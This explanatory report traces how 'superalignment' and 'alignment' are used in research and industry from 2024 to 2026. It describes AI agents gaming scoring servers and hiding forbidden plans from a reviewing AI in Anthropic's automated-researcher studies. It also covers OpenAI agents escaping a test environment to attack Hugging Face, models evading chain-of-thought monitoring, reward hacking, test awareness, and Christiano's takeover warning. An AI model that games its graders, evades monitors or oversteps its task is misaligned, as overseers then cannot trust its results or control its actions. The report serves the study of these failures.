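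In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had introduced the word. Their own definition of superalignment was designing algorithms that learn from "noisy-labeled" data in a scalable way, when a task is too complex for human experts to label reliably and the model is stronger than the experts.

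Huang and colleagues arrived at this definition by looking for hidden assumptions in ordinary assistant training. Training on written demonstrations assumes that every word of them is correct. RLHF assumes that people's preferences are right and that the reward model has learned them perfectly. They argued that neither assumption holds once experts can no longer see what is wrong with an answer.

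The assumptions did not hold for ordinary chatbots either. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so OpenAI was already training on noisy labels in 2022. But the kind of error matters more. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while raters who all miss the same hidden flaw produce the kind of systematic errors that Burns and colleagues' strong models had failed to overcome. An algorithm could therefore handle noise well in general and still fail in the situation the definition describes.

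Huang and colleagues proposed a system in which an attacker writes questions that expose a model's weaknesses, a critic explains what is wrong with the model's answers, and the model learns from the criticism. Human experts check only a small share of the cases. Filan had already raised with Leike the risk that people would train a critic whose criticisms only sound good.

Other papers tie the word to weak-to-strong training. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of training to existing models that handle both pictures and text. They worried that human labels might no longer be good enough and that the models would stop improving as a result, whereas OpenAI had started from the worry that a superintelligence might act against people. By Christiano's distinction, helping a model keep improving on ordinary tasks is mostly capability work.

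Lang, Huang and Li (2026) concluded in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that their method could "help superalignment", so for them superalignment was still something beyond the experiment. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could already answer, and for those questions they used the strong model's own answers as labels instead of the weak supervisor's. This is a more selective version of Burns and colleagues' technique of letting the strong model disagree with its supervisor. It did better than the methods they compared it with on three benchmarks.

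Two theoretical papers from May 2026 do the same. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* refers to a "superalignment program" in which people are the weak supervisors of models that surpass them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the word for supervising such models. In its mathematical setup, a strong model with no pretraining learns nothing useful from a weak supervisor, because noise swamps the signal. The researchers also tested hundreds of checkpoints, versions of language models saved at different stages of pretraining, and found that the ability to outdo a weak supervisor appeared fairly suddenly.

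This supports Burns and colleagues' hope that a supervisor only has to draw out knowledge already in the model. It also supports their worry that the large models had an unfair advantage from being trained on human writing. No existing checkpoint can be used to test how well a weak supervisor would draw out knowledge that nobody has written down.

### A "sustainable symbiotic society"

The broadest meaning comes from Beijing, home of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. In *Redefining Superalignment*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) quoted OpenAI's question about how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and called that definition "somewhat limited". They redefined superalignment as people and AI aligning with each other, as a step toward a "sustainable symbiotic society".

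Zeng and colleagues thought oversight alone would fail because a superintelligence could outwit its overseers, so their proposal has two halves. In the external half, automated tools check for misbehaviour and explain it, while people make the final decisions and update the rules as their values change. In the internal half, developers give the AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy, so that it cares about people without being told to. Zeng and colleagues compared this to the way morality may have grown out of mammals' care for their young.

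They also saw the danger in the second half, which is why they wanted both. A system that understands what people believe and want is better at helping them and at deceiving them, and they cited evidence that language models could already induce false beliefs in others. But if a superintelligence can evade oversight, oversight cannot reliably catch a failure of empathy, so the proposal depends on getting the empathy right first. The paper describes what such a system would need but gives no test for whether a system has it.

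Zeng and colleagues' definition has the same strengths and weaknesses as Yudkowsky's 2015 definition of alignment, which covered whatever makes advanced AI turn out well. It includes the questions that Leike had left to others, such as which values to use and what happens when they change. But two people who want different societies will disagree about whether a system is superaligned, even if they agree about everything it does.

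| What "superalignment" names | Works that use it this way | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning or controlling systems that surpass people | *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*; *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*; Kim and colleagues' survey; *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; Lang and colleagues | A superintelligence that does what people intend, or that they can at least control |
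| Training with supervision that is not good enough | Dong and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | A model that does better than its labels |
| A social ideal | Zeng and colleagues | People and AI living well together |

### Did the new word drift too?

Most of the papers covered here still use "superalignment" to mean aligning systems that surpass people. Some researchers narrowed it to a training method, as companies had done with "alignment" in 2022, while Zeng and colleagues broadened it into a vision of society. Even the papers that changed the meaning usually mentioned OpenAI's meaning before giving their own.

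The prefix probably helped "superalignment" keep its meaning. A reader who sees "alignment" in a paper has to work out how capable the system is, while "super" indicates a superintelligence. It probably also helped that nobody was selling superalignment. Once OpenAI's customers were using models that it called "more aligned", "alignment" described something they could buy, whereas a superaligned product would need a superintelligence.

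The weak point in the definition of "superalignment" is the word "superhuman". Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had already "witnessed superhuman intelligence" in many tasks, and Dong and colleagues described existing models that handle pictures and text as having superhuman capabilities. Anyone who accepts this can apply "superalignment" to today's models without changing its definition. This has some justification, since a model's work can be too advanced for its users to check in one subject and ordinary in others. But OpenAI had chosen the word to stress a much higher level of ability. A model that beats experts at programming contests may still be unable to plan and carry out a treacherous turn.

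### OpenAI's later teams

OpenAI never announced a direct successor to the Superalignment team. In May 2024 it said it was spreading the team's work across its other research, so later reorganisations are relevant only if they affected people who might have inherited that work.

In September 2024 OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam, which it disbanded in February 2026. The name was misleading, because the team's task was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. "Alignment" here mainly meant aligning the company, as it might in any industry.

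In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the same leader as research. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's work had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

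Putting one leader in charge of both research and safety could help or harm work on future systems. That leader can give safety researchers early access to new models, but can also move their chips to a more urgent project.

The following month, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, this happened at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability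 to improve itself, all reporting to Jain.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams became responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether a team organised this way still exists. Constantin admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

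Whoever is right, Preparedness did different work from the old team. It tested, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the old team studied how to make a superintelligence follow human intent. A company needs tests like these to know when a system has become dangerous, but it also needs the old team's kind of research to know what to do if it wants to use the system anyway.

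### Nine copies of Claude

The automated alignment researcher advanced further than any other part of OpenAI's plan, and it did so at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes setting AI agents to work on the Superalignment team's experiment. Two of the five researchers, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the original experiment.

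The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had to find a better way to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Both models were small and publicly available; the strong one had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about 0.5 billion. Each agent had an isolated workspace and a slightly different suggestion about where to start, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. A separate server kept the correct answers and returned only a score, the same "performance gap recovered" that Burns and colleagues had used.

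For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a test in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. This resembles the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. The researchers' best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

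One of their methods, which recovered 78%, shows what they were doing. It estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion using Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | teacher says B) = P(A) × P(teacher says B | A) / P(teacher says B)

Suppose the strong model initially assigns an 80% probability that answer A is better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the probability that A is better falls only to 73%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, it falls to 31%. The strong model then trains on these revised probabilities, and the process repeats. Burns and colleagues had used a single fixed weight for the strong model's predictions, regardless of how reliable the teacher was on a particular question.

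The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of task they had not optimised for. It recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, and the code result was still about double the researchers' own. The second method they tested recovered 75% of the gap in mathematics but made the results on code worse.

The results did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's own products. The researchers tried only one method on it, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own opinion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the method based on Bayes' rule, which was good but not the best.

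The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Even agents that didn't cheat could submit unlimited attempts, which tends to inflate the best score, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence.

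Leike argued in 2023 that checking alignment research is easier than doing it, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Wen and colleagues' experience supports Leike, because understanding and verifying their agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. But they chose a problem with known answers so that a computer could score it, and they warned that agents rewarded only for scores may eventually produce ideas that people cannot follow. They hoped that a general method for weak-to-strong training would let them train agents on vaguer work that has no known answers, such as planning a research project.

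### Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks, social bias and revealing private information. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one for up to 48 hours. The copies trained small public models for about half an hour at a time and could not have those models imitate Claude or any other stronger model.

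For each safety test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and then takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving a model on only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

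The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a scoring system) of the gap. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for competing ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted one. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

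Leike had argued that people only need to align each model well enough for it to help align the next. In the experiment closest to this plan, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

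The comparison somewhat favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a system far more capable than its supervisor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

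The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. The researchers noted that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. They also recognised that an agent can only reduce failures that somebody knows how to measure. The web version of their report has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. A treacherous turn is not well characterised in this sense, because a system waiting for its chance would pass the tests.

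Anthropic hardly used the word "superalignment" for any of this. The April technical report mentions the "ultimate superalignment problem" once, when it explains that people will have to supervise models much smarter than themselves. The summary for general readers calls the alignment of such models "scalable oversight", though that term usually refers to ways of judging a model's work. The August report cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement for the idea of automating alignment research, but calls the work "alignment". The report's ten failures include bias and jailbreaks, which OpenAI had left to other teams when it set up the Superalignment team.

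## What developers and critics mean by "alignment" in 2025 and 2026

Like Anthropic, other companies used "alignment" to mean both a chatbot's manners and the prevention of catastrophe, sometimes on the same page.

### Polite chatbots and obedient hackers

IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, an explainer that cites work from late 2025, defines alignment as making sure that a language model's outputs match human values in a way that benefits "users, developers and society at large". This definition covers a model's outputs but not its goals. The explainer gives Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" as the usual aims of alignment. IBM says alignment makes products behave predictably in the short term and is essential in the long term for reducing the existential dangers of AGI and superintelligence.

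IBM also uses "outer alignment" for training that corrects a finished model and "inner alignment" for improving the text that a model first learns from. Safety researchers had long used "outer alignment" to mean that the training objective matches what people want, and "inner alignment" to mean that the trained model adopts that objective. Someone who knew only the researchers' definitions could conclude from IBM's page that better training text solves the problem of inner alignment, which it may not.

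On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented a new model as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". The model looks for flaws in software and confirms that an attacker could exploit them. One heading pairs "stronger alignment" with being "better at staying within bounds". An assistant trained to be harmless in Anthropic's 2021 sense might well refuse to break into anything, but GPT‑6 Cyber counts as aligned if it breaks into only what a researcher has authorised.

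OpenAI tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment and surrounding it with other services that were deliberately easy to attack. Attacking any of them counted as a violation. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model committed violations in 0.07% of runs, or about one in 1,400, when it had no safety instructions. Its predecessor had done so in 5.51%, or about one in 18. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it had the instructions.

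That is a large improvement in something customers would care about. But OpenAI based the test on the attack its agents made on Hugging Face in July while pursuing an assigned task. The result therefore shows that OpenAI could greatly reduce a failure it had already seen, but it is weaker evidence about temptations that nobody has thought to include in a test.

### Pachocki's goal alignment and value alignment

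Two months before that release, Pachocki (2026), Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, had written about the same incident in a much less cheerful essay, *An Alien Mind*. He called alignment the core problem in AI research, described it as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and divided it into two parts.

Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone sets for it. This includes following instructions in the right order of priority and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment is about the system's own principles, and whether it acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Pachocki wrote that an aligned AI should act with "honesty and integrity, and love for humanity".

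Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent to shorten the waiting list for hip operations by Friday. The agent works hard and obeys every rule, but notices that no rule prevents it from removing patients from the list if they haven't replied to a letter. A value-aligned agent would see what was wrong with that, and a goal-aligned agent might too, if it had thought about why the manager wanted a shorter list. Pachocki accepted that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment can be blurry.

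Pachocki said that when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value alignment, because training can cover only some of the situations a system will meet. As machines become smarter, they work with more abstract concepts in settings less like those they were trained in, often alongside other AI systems. When their instructions don't cover a situation, what they do depends on how they have generalised from the values they were taught. Pachocki also wanted those values to hold whether or not the AI thinks people are watching, a condition that Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing machine would not meet.

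The distinction cuts across the one OpenAI had made in 2023. "Superalignment" marked off a level of capability, whereas Pachocki's terms mark off kinds of success, and either kind can be missing at any level:

| | Today's systems | Systems much smarter than people |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal alignment** | GPT-6 Cyber attacks only the targets a researcher has authorised | A superintelligence follows human intent, as the Superalignment team wanted |
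| **Value alignment** | An agent avoids a harmful shortcut that nobody has forbidden | A superintelligence treats people well when nobody can check its work |

Christiano's intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its operator wants, belongs mostly in the first row. It also partly fits the second because operators want many things they never mention. The hospital manager presumably doesn't want to lose patients, so an agent that knew this and deleted them anyway would fail both Christiano's test and Pachocki's.

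If the operator wants something terrible, an intent-aligned system would help, while a value-aligned one should refuse. Value alignment therefore offers some protection against the faithful but dangerous assistants that worried Wei Dai, although it gives more power to whoever chooses the values. It also brings back the problem that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015, because a system with firm principles of its own may resist people who want to correct those principles.

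How good an AI's values have to be depends on what kind of system people build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to an argument it attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI with slightly wrong or alien motives would be disastrous. It accepts that this is a real danger in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but says nobody needs to build one. It describes less danger from AI of intermediate ability, which it considers the most direct responsibility of human alignment researchers. If that is right, an automated alignment researcher could have imperfect values and still be safe enough to use.

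### Aligned, or apparently aligned?

In 2023 David Krueger complained that people confused alignment with existential safety. In 2026 he went further in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, arguing that the loose uses of "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is.

Krueger considered getting GPT-3 to act as though it wanted to follow instructions a real alignment problem, and one that made researchers take seriously a subject many of them had dismissed. He objected when researchers began using "alignment" to mean getting models to *do* what people want, which also depends on the models' ability.

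The confusion most relevant to companies' announcements is between a system that is aligned and one that someone has good reason to believe is aligned. Krueger called finding those reasons "the assurance problem" and thought it might be much harder than alignment itself, because developers shape a model by trial and error and can't look up its goals afterwards. He wrote that when a company calls its model aligned, this means only that the model seems aligned to the company. The Superalignment team had avoided this confusion by treating evidence that would convince other researchers as part of the solution.

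OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra, the model on which it based GPT-6 Cyber, show why the distinction matters. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But under some adversarial conditions Astra was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The number of flags depends on both things:

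flags = cases of misbehaviour × share of them that the monitor notices

In a hypothetical example, Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor detects 80% of the cases, producing 80 flags. If Astra produces 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times with the monitor detecting only 40%. Detection is unlikely to fall that steeply. OpenAI also found Astra substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, which a tester can usually judge from the answers alone, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, though the flag count cannot establish how much.

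Pachocki shared much of Krueger's concern. He wrote that being able to test alignment techniques was arguably even more important than the techniques themselves. OpenAI's main way of testing them, he wrote, was to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and this was getting less reliable. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide a bad plan. But newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can work out more without writing anything down.

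Krueger listed other ways the word "alignment" reassures people too easily. It suggests that a model either is or isn't aligned, when every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much is acceptable. It lets people treat a tool that follows instructions as evidence about an agent they might hand "the keys to the kingdom". It also suggests that solving the technical problem would be enough, although an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit and not people.

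Krueger offered no evidence of how readers understand the word, and Pachocki's essay shows that using it loosely doesn't have to mislead anyone. Pachocki called Astra "significantly better aligned" than Sol, but he also concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A customer who read only the announcement of "aligned cybersecurity agents" would be more likely to make the mistake Krueger described.

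### Bad code and bad character

Krueger and Pachocki both used "alignment" for chatbots and for superintelligence, which makes sense if training an assistant and aligning a superhuman system are the same problem at different levels of difficulty. Some of the best evidence that the two are related comes from an experiment that made a model worse.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. When they asked it questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. A version trained on secure code did not do this. This result is hard to explain if assistant training teaches only style and format, as the LIMA paper had proposed.

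The effect was real but easy to exaggerate. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

OpenAI researchers soon produced the same effect without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, then trained copies of GPT-4o on them. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to bad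 answers also produced the effect, even though a score carries far less information than a written example.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered copies. Their explanation is that the model's original training text contained many unpleasant characters, and that rewarding one kind of bad conduct made the model behave like one of them. In one test, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

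Later work suggested that the finding applied less widely. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on the insecure code, each one twice, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code answered that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code answered that it would confront the person with a gun. Across all the models, size and misalignment were correlated at 0.67. That trend is worrying if it continues, but it is based on 13 models that differed in more than size. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters had found the opposite trend, though its result was not statistically significant.

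The quick cure is also less certain than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples appeared to restore it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They tested only one base model, but a recovery that depends on the length of the answers is poor evidence that the model's values changed.

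In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the bad characters to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as its content, and ordinary human writing may be less dangerous than the first experiments suggested.

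The word "misaligned" may cover more than one condition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separately measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and hostility to humanity, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall score could have very different scores on the individual behaviours. The researchers also tried to distinguish misbehaviour from lost ability, which the usual method can confuse.

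These experiments support the view that narrow training can affect more than the task, and that researchers can already study this effect. They are weaker evidence about a superhuman system. The persona explanation depends on characters that a model learned from human writing, and a system that learned mostly in other ways might not contain them. The altered models also stated their bad intentions when asked, whereas a machine capable of a treacherous turn would hide them.

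### Two ways to train values, and how each fails

Pachocki described two main methods developers use to align models and thought each had a weakness that would matter more as models improved.

The first is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning. Another AI usually grades the model's actions against a reward model or a written set of principles. Pachocki considered this very effective on average, but its success depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model generalizes to those it doesn't.

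His example was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had kept to one boundary, against manipulating people into giving them access, but they did other things that were outside their task and went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. On the narrowest reading of his terms, the agents were goal-aligned because they were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. On a wider reading they failed at goal alignment too, because understanding what people want includes knowing that OpenAI did not want its tests to become attacks on another company. By Christiano's definition, it matters whether the agents misjudged OpenAI's wishes or disregarded them, which can't be determined from the break-in alone.

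The second method uses what a model learns from its original training text. Developers can add text that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards the better characters it already knows. IBM's explainer describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, *Safety Pretraining*. *Safety Pretraining* measured how often jailbreaks succeeded after a model was trained further on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken safety training. With unfiltered text, jailbreaks succeeded 38.8% of the time. Removing every risky passage raised the rate to 43.8%, apparently because the model had never learned how to respond to such material. Rewriting many of the risky passages with ethical and historical context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding conversations about why some requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

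This is encouraging evidence that early training can produce values that survive some later training. But training on school mathematics does little to test a model's principles. Pachocki worried that a model trained to achieve very hard objectives can learn "to reason in a motivated way", twisting aligned-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thought this had probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model, though he did not say which.

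Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy for emergent misalignment shows why this second weakness is hard to avoid. They found that models had usually learned to write insecure code before becoming broadly misaligned, so stopping training early prevented the broad misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. That works when a model learns the task quickly, but a developer who wants a model to solve a problem no person has solved can't stop early without giving up on the problem.

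Both of the weaknesses Pachocki described are failures of generalisation, and both had already appeared in existing systems. A failure like the one at Hugging Face is good evidence that a method is unreliable, but fixing it is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a more capable system will meet situations and find options that today's tests leave out. Pachocki did not claim to have a way around this. He said nobody had a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and people were unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. This is partly why he still wanted an automated researcher to work on alignment.

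### Learning to please the grader

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano began the first by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them.

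One of his reasons was a flaw in the kind of training he had helped to invent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his worry that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Bai and colleagues had seen a language model exploit the quirks of its reward model in 2022, but four years later models worked on much harder tasks and had many more ways to cheat.

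A simple calculation shows why harder tasks make the problem worse. Let *p* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a faked success gets past the grader. If both take the same effort, training favours faking whenever

q > p

Suppose fakes get past the grader 10% of the time. If honest attempts at a task succeed 90% of the time, they earn nine times as much reward as fakes. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, fakes earn five times as much. A company with the same grader, training method and intentions could therefore train an honest assistant on easy work and a dishonest one on hard work.

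It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes worse in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit the grading of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Domingues and colleagues cite later studies in which this kind of cheating led to broader misalignment, including one that used a company's actual training tasks.

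Christiano also warned that tests are becoming less informative. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in the last lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. An ordinary model can do this without a secret plan, because training has rewarded it for satisfying graders. But the habit makes it harder to distinguish from a model that does have one.

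His forecast of a takeover is a judgement, unlike the experimental results. He knows the methods well and has some access to a leading company's thinking, but no one has a record of predicting such events, and he says "high" rather than giving a number. His account of the cause is easier to test, because researchers can measure how often current models cheat and whether they cheat more as tasks get harder.

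On that account, training an assistant and aligning a superhuman system are largely one problem. Both depend on whether a model learns what people wanted or only what they rewarded, and on how it behaves where they gave it no guidance. The strongest case for calling them two problems is that people may be unable to check whether a superhuman system is aligned. They can check much of an assistant's work and correct what they dislike, but a more capable system may detect when it is being tested and produce work too advanced for them to judge. Krueger added that AI systems may design the first superintelligence, which could then work so differently from today's models that people would need completely different methods to align it and to find out whether they had succeeded.
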